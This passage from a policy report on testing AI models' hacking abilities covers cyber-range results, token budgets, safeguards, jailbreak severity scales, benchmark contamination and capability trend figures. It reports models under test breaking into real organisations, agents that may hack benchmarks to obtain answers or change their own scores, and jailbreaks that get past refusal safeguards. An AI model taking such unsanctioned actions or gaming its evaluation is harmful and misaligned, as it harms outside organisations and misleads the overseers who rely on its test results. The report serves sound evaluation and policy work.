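AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to answer part of that question. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. The range took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for malicious activity).

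AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy, which is the most important difference from the earlier ranges. A model that succeeds on The Last Ones has found a route that the designers knew about. Success on Zero Energy is therefore much stronger evidence of independent ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers cannot be sure that the model missed anything.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. Each had to gain administrative control of the simulated company's research systems without human help. The times and costs below come from Zorz, who took them from AISI's technical report.

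| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run counts as a failure, both Astra models can complete the attack, and the difference between them is in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and about 40% of the money that GPT-6 Astra did.

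Many headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time needed to make a test with the time needed to pass it, so it doesn't show how AI compares with human attackers. The median is the better figure for planning. At $168, the computing cost would hardly deter a criminal group, although the group would also need access to such a model without its safeguards.

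AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This should concern officials who plan to judge danger from a checklist of known attack techniques, because a model that does its own research may use techniques that are not on the list. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models.

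The dates also matter for policy. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. Testing before release can inform the developer and the government in time, but a hospital or company that relied on AISI's public report got its warning two weeks after the launch.

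### How the test conditions affected the result

AISI acknowledged the test's limits, and Zorz and Thesis9 list them in detail. The second column of the table below is a judgement about the direction of each effect, not a measurement.

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' task |
|---|---|
| No security team watched or responded | Easier |
| The models had more internal access at the start than AISI intended | Easier |
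| One built-in Windows protection was off, because it worked badly with the simulation | Easier |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than for a member of the public |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| No human expert guided the models | Harder than for a skilled attacker who uses a model as an assistant |

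The network's small size could have helped or hindered the models, because a small network has fewer weak points but is easier to navigate. *RangeFactory* (2026) gives some idea of how large the second effect is. Its benchmark places each of 287 attack routes in four matched networks of different sizes. From the smallest network to the largest, the four models' success rates fell by about ten percentage points, and attempts took 71% to 84% longer. If size had a similar effect in Zero Energy, it could not explain why the Astra models succeeded every time. The comparison is rough, however, because the RangeFactory models started with information on which services had flaws and had only an hour per attempt. The experiment also keeps the attack route the same as the network grows, so it does not measure the effect of the extra ways into a large company's network.

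The lack of cloud services is harder to allow for. AISI acknowledges that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is now unusual. Most organisations depend on outside firms to manage their logins and much of their security. Zero Energy provides no direct evidence about attacks on those services, so officials should not use it to estimate what share of companies a model could break into.

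Giving models internet access makes a test more realistic but less safe. A real attacker can look things up online, so a test without internet access may understate what a model can do. But AISI disclosed earlier in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. A government that runs ranges should probably accept some loss of realism to prevent this.

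### What the set-up error changes

An error in the network's configuration let the models reach some of the company's internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended. The models still had no login details. AISI says they in effect began from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold.

The results therefore show what the Astra models can do once inside a network, not that either can break into a hardened one from outside. Those abilities are a serious danger in themselves, because one careless employee or stolen password can give an attacker a foothold. An official advising companies could reasonably use Zero Energy to argue for stronger internal barriers, but it is much weaker support for claims about the outer defences.

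Comparisons between the three models are more robust because the error gave all of them the same advantage. It cannot explain why two models succeeded on every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. Sol's failures also show that the error alone was not enough for a model to take over the network, though AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different instructions.

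The comparison with The Last Ones also still holds fairly well, because AISI had described the Mythos Preview result as applying where an attacker already has access to the network. Going from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about seven months is real progress, even if the first barrier was easier to get past than AISI planned. AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two results.

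Errors of this kind are especially hard to catch in a range without a planned route, because testers can't spot them by noticing that a model has left the intended path. They have to study the record of each attempt to find out whether the model overcame a realistic defence or benefited from a mistake in the simulation. A government that builds such a range should budget for that work and publish what it finds, as AISI did here.

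### What absent defenders change

Zero Energy had security software that could block or flag particular actions, but no security staff to investigate alarms, disconnect machines and lock the intruder out.

Some academics had tested models against automatic defences more than a year earlier. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on challenges of increasing complexity. In three challenges, an up-to-date web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests to a website, protected the target. No model got past a firewall in five attempts. Liu and colleagues concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat".

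That conclusion no longer holds for newer models. By June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had found that leading models could get past some defences on individual machines, although their results varied a lot from run to run and they often failed in long attacks. Zero Energy then showed two models succeeding every time on a whole network with endpoint protection. The original firewall result may still be correct for the seven models tested, which included small ones such as GPT-5-mini. Officials should treat any finding that "models cannot do this" as applying only to the models tested, at the time of the test.

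No published test shows how the Astra models would do against a human security team. Their results could be very different from those on a range with no defenders, where mistakes carry no risk of detection. In the example at the start of this section, allowing second tries raised the rate of completed attacks from 19% to 92%. If each failed step also carried a 50% risk that defenders would notice and end the attack, the rate would be about 43%.

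Some evidence suggests that models are easy to notice when they attack. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that their attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* also found that models left warning signals when they faced defences. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the skill on which GPT-6 Astra had barely improved. None of this covers GPT-6.2 Astra, and the NCSC's observation is old by the standards of this field.

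*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of a defender by having a second AI agent protect the network. Without a defender, Claude Opus 4.6 took over a simulated company network in 4 hours 11 minutes and gained full control of 11 of its 13 machines. When another copy of Opus 4.6 defended, the attacker still took over the network, but it needed more than 12 hours and captured only six machines. A different model made almost no difference as defender, as the attack took 4 hours 45 minutes and again captured 11 machines.

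These are single runs, and in another session without any defender the attacker captured only six machines and did not finish, so the experiment can't reliably measure how much defenders help. It does suggest that the condition "with defenders" is too vague for a rule, because the quality of the defender may determine the result.

Real organisations differ just as much. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which staff from the US cybersecurity agency attacked two organisations to test their defences. They gained control of the central account system in both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. A test in which nobody responds would have been fairly realistic for the other organisation.

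Zero Energy is therefore a poor guide to the danger for a bank with a large security team on duty day and night, but a better guide for an organisation that has good software and nobody reading its alarms. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to react. But a company whose security staff work an eight-hour day leaves its network unwatched for the other 16 hours, slightly longer than the median run. Advice to such companies should focus on round-the-clock monitoring.

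### Using a range result in a decision

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better agent software, a larger budget or a human helper could improve on them. If a model breaks into a hardened network on a range under stated conditions, it can do at least that much, and the regulator has a reason to limit who may use it without safeguards. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that software and budget, so a rule that clears a model after a failure is harder to defend than one that restricts a model after a success.

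The number of runs can also give false confidence. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 78%, it would win twelve times in a row only about once in 20 tries, so the true rate is probably higher. But all twelve runs were on Zero Energy. They show that the model can beat that network reliably, and are much weaker evidence about any other. A government would learn more from twelve runs spread over four networks than from twelve on one, even if the success rate on each were less certain.

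Building several networks is expensive, and ranges soon become too easy. Models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it more than doubles during five months of building. A government should therefore make a new range much harder than the best current models can handle, and design it so that testers can make it harder later, for example by adding defenders who respond or by moving the starting point outside the network. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately, which will show both whether a model can break in and what it can do once inside.

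The older ranges are still worth running because they can show when an open-weight model first becomes able to reliably take over a weakly defended network.

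## Setting the conditions of a test run

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three attempts at each of 39 puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The model refused 106 of the 117 attempts and succeeded in 9.4%. In a later run, after the testers' account had passed an OpenAI verification check, it scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the runs. An official who quotes either figure without its conditions will still mislead people.

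### The token budget

A token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Testers set one because long runs cost money. Until late 2025 a low cap did little harm, because most models soon got stuck and wasted any extra budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this is not true of newer models. AISI ran some of its private tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular ran a similar test on its own tasks. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

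AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that solves 30% of a set of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and gains four points with each doubling, would solve 40% with about 14 million tokens and about 47% with 50 million. If extra safeguards were required at 40%, a tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would report a score well below the threshold.

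AISI's study of seven models on its cyber ranges also found no plateau in performance up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. A 59% gain would take Claude Opus 4.6 from its average of 9.8 steps on The Last Ones to about 15.6, or roughly 1.7 more steps for each doubling of the budget. If that rate held, which nobody has shown, the model would need more than nine further doublings to average all 32 steps, and the cost of a run would rise from about $85 to more than $40,000.

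A newer model can get the same result for much less money. According to NIST, Kimi K3, released five months after Opus 4.6, finished the range within 100 million tokens in one of ten attempts.

A report that a model "cannot" do something usually means that the model did not do it within a certain budget. Officials should ask for the success rate at several budgets. If the rate was still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score understates what the model can do. If it levelled off well before that, a larger budget would probably have made little difference with that agent software.

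Some models' scores do level off as the budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on an international joint testing exercise, found that a much larger budget brought one model negligible gains on Cybench. AISI also notes evidence that the trend may not hold for all software-engineering tasks.

A flat curve can be misleading when spending on each attempt is capped. Kassianik and colleagues compared results at 80 cents per attempt with results at full budget and found no gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Cybench. But they had capped its attempts at 75 cents, so the comparison could not have shown one.

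A government can afford high token limits for these tests. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow tasks would cost about $4,800 per model. The latest models may cost more to run, but cost is a weak reason to set a low limit when the result will decide whether a company can release a product.

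### What a success costs

A success rate measured with a large budget is a guide to what a well-funded attacker could do. To judge how many others could afford the same attack, an official also needs the cost per success, which Irregular defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model finishes a range in one of ten runs and each run costs $85, a success costs $850.

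The cost per success depends on the budget. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money only prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the budget where this cost is lowest to avoid overspending. That budget is sensible for estimating the price of an attack, but it may be too small for testing whether a model has reached an ability threshold, because a larger budget can still raise the success rate.

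Kassianik and colleagues applied this approach to many models by capping the cost of each attempt. The table shows some of their results on Cybench.

| Model | Cap per attempt | Puzzles solved | Attempts refused | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 |
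| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first run | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |

Sol has the lowest cost per solved puzzle because its refusals cost almost nothing. The cost should always appear next to the success rate, because an official who saw only the last column would take Sol for the most economical hacking tool in the table. The costs also appear to be about three times what Irregular's definition would give, because each is the spending on all three rounds of attempts divided by the average number of puzzles solved in one round.

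The size of the cap also affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.8 trailed DeepSeek V4 Flash by 20.5 percentage points with a cap of 80 cents per attempt, and by 11.9 points at full budget.

A cap on tokens can also favour different models than a cap on money. The AI Security Institute reports that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. A test that gives every model the same number of tokens does not capture this advantage of cheap models, though the extra attempts might achieve little, because V4-Pro made less progress on the range than an older mid-tier Claude model.

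Extra money may help attackers more than defenders. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on BOTS v1, a public exercise in which an analyst investigates attacks on a fictional company by searching its security logs. Doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, with about an eighth as many tool calls as Flash. One old exercise with 31 scored questions is weak evidence about defensive work in general, but the result is still a good reason to compare attack and defence at several budgets before concluding that a model helps one side more.

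### Elicitation

A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because the agent software lost track of earlier work, lacked a necessary tool or gave unclear instructions. These faults can only lower a score, so a score from a weak set-up is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The AI Security Institute says that its comparison of open-weight and closed models probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. If so, the true lag is probably somewhat shorter than the four to seven months it measured. "Slightly" is the institute's judgement, and it does not report how large the shortfall is.

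The institute also could not tell from its range results whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Poor planning is the less reassuring cause, because outsiders may be able to make up for it with better agent software after the model's release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model when that happens.

No regulator can require testers to bring out a model's full ability, because nobody knows what the maximum is. A rule could instead require the same stated minimum effort for every model and let the developer also submit results from its own best set-up. Some settings deserve more attention than others. In the joint testing exercise, the choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success rates, while most of the factors the testers examined had little effect. Those results come from models available by January 2026, so a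 regulator should repeat the check on newer ones.

### Safeguards on or off

A test with the safeguards on measures the product that customers get. A test with them off measures the model underneath.

An official needs results with the safeguards off to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or how well a company must protect it from theft, since a thief would not be bound by the safeguards. Officials also need these results to assess a planned open-weight release. The AI Security Institute notes that anyone who holds a model's parameters can often undo its refusal training easily, and that the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. Deciding whether to let the public use a closed model requires results with the safeguards on and off, along with a test of how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Results with the safeguards on are the better guide to what ordinary criminals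 can do with a commercial chatbot.

When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested the American models with safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measured the models' underlying abilities. The public versions of the American models would have refused more often.

Outside testers often can't get a model without its safeguards. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused every attempt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score published for Fable 5 may therefore partly measure Opus 4.8. Academics and testing firms cannot test such a model without its safeguards unless the company helps, so a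 government that wants to know what the model can do needs an agreement or a legal power to test it with the safeguards off.

Safeguards need separate tests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a user who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and account checks may stop a persistent user. The refusal rate also does not measure how dangerous the answers were.

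A test of safeguards should also count the legitimate work they block. Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals in 5 of Fable 5's 93 attempts at purely defensive investigations.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026 a dispute over one jailbreak took Fable 5 off the market. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

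Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the project a standardized benchmark. But the draft that Anthropic later published contains no fixed set of tasks. It is a severity scale on which people rate each jailbreak by four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
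- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The ratings combine into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever its other ratings. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

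Such a scale would have given Anthropic and the government common terms in June. If Anthropic's account of the weaker models is right, the Amazon jailbreak would rate low on capability gain.

That criterion is also the scale's main weakness as a basis for law, because a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

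That is reasonable for a single old flaw, but the same logic applies when AI models improve together. A jailbreak that helps an attacker a great deal could rate low because a rival's model already helps as much. A government that used the scale should therefore separately measure the model's absolute capability. It should also have someone other than the developer assign the ratings, since a low rating would save the developer trouble. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

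### Contamination and faulty scoring

Small budgets, weak agent software and refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Other faults can make it look more capable, so a score is a lower bound on its ability only if testers have ruled out those faults. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) groups the weaknesses of security benchmarks into three classes. The paper came out of a workshop at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany.

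Abdelnabi and colleagues call the first class benchmark vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the test itself. An agent that is good at breaking into systems may break into the test and get the answers or change its own score. They cite an audit in which agents could get full marks this way on well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench. They recommend strictly separating the agent from the answers and planting hidden marker values that an agent solving the task honestly would never see. If a marker turns up in an agent's output, the testers should discard the score. They also suggest having an agent try to cheat, with a budget of perhaps $10,000, before anyone trusts the benchmark.

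The second class, temporal staleness, includes contamination. Fixed tasks become outdated as software makers repair the flaws and people publish the solutions, which then enter the training data of newer models. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by giving models the BOTS v1 questions without the logs or any tools. GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% and Fable 5 scored 14.6%. The first two models had probably been trained on the answers, though the check cannot prove it. Because the effect varied so much between models, an official could not correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

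Runtime uncertainty, the third class, covers what can go wrong during a run. The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. It may also interfere with its own test. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a faulty testing tool. The tool crashes, and the grader credits the agent with finding a flaw in the target. They recommend repeating runs and reporting the spread and the worst case as well as the average. In a test of attack ability, the worst case for the public is the model's best run, so a report should include that run too.

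The main argument for keeping tasks private is to avoid contamination. But outsiders cannot check private tasks, such as AISI's narrow tasks and the classified American test. *AgentCyberRange* argues for open ranges partly because others can reproduce the results. Even private tasks pass through the developer's servers when the model runs there, so a government should get a binding promise that the company will not train on test traffic.

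Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a compromise in which testers keep one stable set of tasks to track trends and add a changing set based on recently disclosed flaws. The changing set should count for more in a release decision. A government could also publish its private tasks after retiring them, so outsiders could check whether the difficulty ratings were fair.

### Containment

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic found its models had broken into three organisations.

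AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions during a test that AISI had deliberately made permissive, with open internet access and some safeguards off. Out-Law reports that AISI listed both conditions among the possible contributing factors. Whoever approves a test should therefore decide explicitly whether the model gets internet access, and name a person who watches the run and can stop it.

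### What a published result should state

AISI and Irregular note that some organisations now publish the limits they set on a test but that the practice is inconsistent. Every item in the table below already appears in at least one published report, so a government could reasonably require all of them. An official should not clear a model based on a report that leaves out the token budget or the state of the safeguards.

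| What to state | Published example |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | AISI noted that its May results for Mythos Preview came from a newer version than its earlier ones |
| Number of tasks and attempts | The AI Security Institute used 70 narrow tasks with five attempts each, and ten runs per model on The Last Ones |
| Limits on tokens, time or money | The same study allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million per range run |
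| Elicitation effort | The institute said that it had not tuned its set-up for open-weight models |
| State of the safeguards | NIST said that testers had disabled them on the closed American models |
| Refusals and technical failures | Kassianik and colleagues counted both as failures and gave the number of each |
| Results at each stage | NIST gave the number of ExploitBench tasks on which each model reached each milestone |
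| Margin of error | NIST gave 95% confidence intervals |
| Check for contamination | Kassianik and colleagues gave models the BOTS v1 questions without the evidence |
| Differences from real conditions | NIST said that The Last Ones has no defenders and a deliberately planted route |
| Errors in the set-up | AISI disclosed the extra access that models had at the start of Zero Energy |

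## Turning results into figures that can be compared

A fully documented score shows what one model did on one test, but not how fast models are improving or how far one model trails another. Testers have published three kinds of figure that address those questions. A time horizon expresses ability as a length of human working time, a common scale combines several benchmarks into one number, and a lag measures how many months one model is behind another.

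### Time horizons

The research non-profit METR devised the time-horizon method for software engineering, and Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied it to hacking. Testers first estimate how long a human expert would need for each task. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve that gives its chance of success at each level of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

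Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. METR's main idea was to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Models solve most short tasks and fewer long ones, so the curve of success rate against task length slopes downwards. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, and its 50% horizon is four hours. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours, and 4 to 1 at one hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Both figures are correct, so an official who hears that a model "can do four-hour tasks" should ask what success rate the claim assumes.

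Peters (2025) argues in *Extending cyber task horizons* that these figures are meant to make results easy to understand and cannot give a definite verdict on risk. A policymaker can understand a statement such as "models succeed half the time at six-minute tasks" without knowing anything about the benchmark. But a three-hour horizon can be misread as meaning that a model matches a human expert on any three hours of work. The AI Security Institute notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. The institute qualifies its own result more carefully, estimating that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it has 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in the institute's private set.

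The human times are often the weakest part of the data. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In the first study by Peters, a software engineer working alone, AI helped to produce most of the estimates. For the Cybench puzzles, Peters used the time the first competing team took to find the answer. Because elite teams work fast, their times make the tasks look shorter and the models less capable than they are. Peters thinks this may explain much of the difference between the study's best horizon of six minutes and the roughly one hour that METR had found for software engineering.

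### Doubling times

AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months, and later one of 4.7 months. Yearly growth is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months, so the first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second about 5.9 times. The first estimate covered both the 50% and the 80% horizon, and the second covered the 80% horizon.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
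|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for progress since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

A planner forecasting when the 80% horizon would grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would have needed 4.9 doublings, which take 39 months at the November rate or 23 months at the February rate. Both forecasts would have been far too slow. By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

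Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend, but two models are too few to establish a faster one, and the AI Security Institute says it is unclear whether one has begun. The older estimate also rests on a small number of models. Depending on which one is left out, the doubling time ranges from 4.1 months (7.6-fold growth a year) to 5.0 months (5.3-fold). Officials can rely on the finding that ability has grown several-fold each year, but the exact rate is too uncertain to base a timetable on.

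Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, made a separate estimate. It grew out of the earlier hobby project, according to Peters in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Its study covers 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both above the study's trend lines. AISI and Lyptus used different tasks and different experts, so their agreement on a doubling time of around five months is useful support for that figure. However, both measure difficulty by human time, so any general fault in that method would affect the two estimates alike.

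A model's horizon depends heavily on the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the budget from two million to ten million tokens. If horizons double every 5.7 months, the same increase from newer models would take about ten months. Anyone who compares horizons measured with different budgets could therefore mistake the effect of a larger budget for progress between models.

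Horizons from different studies are also hard to compare. The best model in Peters's first study was released in April 2025 and had a horizon of six minutes. If horizons rose from six minutes to 3.1 hours by February 2026, they doubled every two months, much faster than the trend in either study. But the first study gave each model only one attempt at each task and at most 25 tool uses, and its estimates of how long the tasks take humans were rougher. These differences probably account for much of the apparent rise.

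### One scale for several benchmarks

Item response theory doesn't require timing humans on the tasks, because it estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results. Exam designers developed it to compare students who had answered different questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The method rates a task as difficult if only strong models solve it, and rates a model as strong if it solves difficult tasks. It estimates both together by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

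CAISI uses the time-horizon formula but replaces human time with estimated difficulty and drops the factor a. It therefore assumes that success falls off equally sharply on every task. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

CAISI reports ability in points, and a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1, so the stronger model's odds are 10, which is a chance of about 91%. How much the same advantage raises the chance of success depends on the weaker model's chance.

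| Weaker model's chance | Chance for a model 200 points higher | Chance for a model 400 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A 400-point gap therefore matters most on tasks that the weaker model usually fails, and makes almost no difference on tasks that are easy for both models.

The scale lets testers compare models that have not taken exactly the same tests. For hacking, CAISI combined ExploitBench, its own set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, and older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of the puzzle set and used the scale to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set.

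A single number cannot show that a model is better at one kind of hacking than another. CAISI's July results include a clear case.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CAISI's capture-the-flag puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% |

If every item within a test were equally hard, the ExploitBench scores would put Mythos Preview about 116 points above GPT-5.5, and the puzzle scores would put it about 39 points below. Only the 116-point difference is too large to be chance. The combined scale gives a single gap between the two models, and the size of that gap depends on how much of each test the scale includes.

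Officials should also check which scale a figure comes from. In May 2026, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a task. However, hacking was only one of five equally weighted fields on that scale, which also included mathematics and the natural sciences, so the gap does not measure how much better GPT-5.5 is at attacking computers.

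### Lag in months

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, AISI found the closed model with the most similar results to an open-weight model and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 most closely matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

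The published lag of four to seven months covers these two matches and is not a margin of error, so the lag for another model or skill can fall outside it. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-tier model seven months older, so its lag there was more than seven months.

The four-month match is fairly robust. AISI found the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token limit to 50 million per task. CAISI used different tests and also concluded that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's.

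The choice of tests can still change a lag greatly. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lag is about two months on results the developer selected, five months on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and eight months on CAISI's tests across five fields. CAISI's figure is a more credible measure of general ability than the developer's, because some of its tests were private and it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not choose ones that made the model look weak. But AISI's figure is the most relevant to cyber policy.

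A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. The middle of AISI's range for most of 2025 is a lag of eight months. With a doubling time of eight months, the leading closed model's horizon would then be twice as long as the best open-weight model's. The middle of the newer range is 5.5 months, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the closed model's horizon would be about 2.3 times as long. By this rough calculation, the difference in ability did not shrink even though the lag did. Defenders had fewer months to prepare for attacks that were advancing faster.

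The lag also doesn't account for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who waits five months for an open-weight model then gets the same result for about 1/45 of the cost.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

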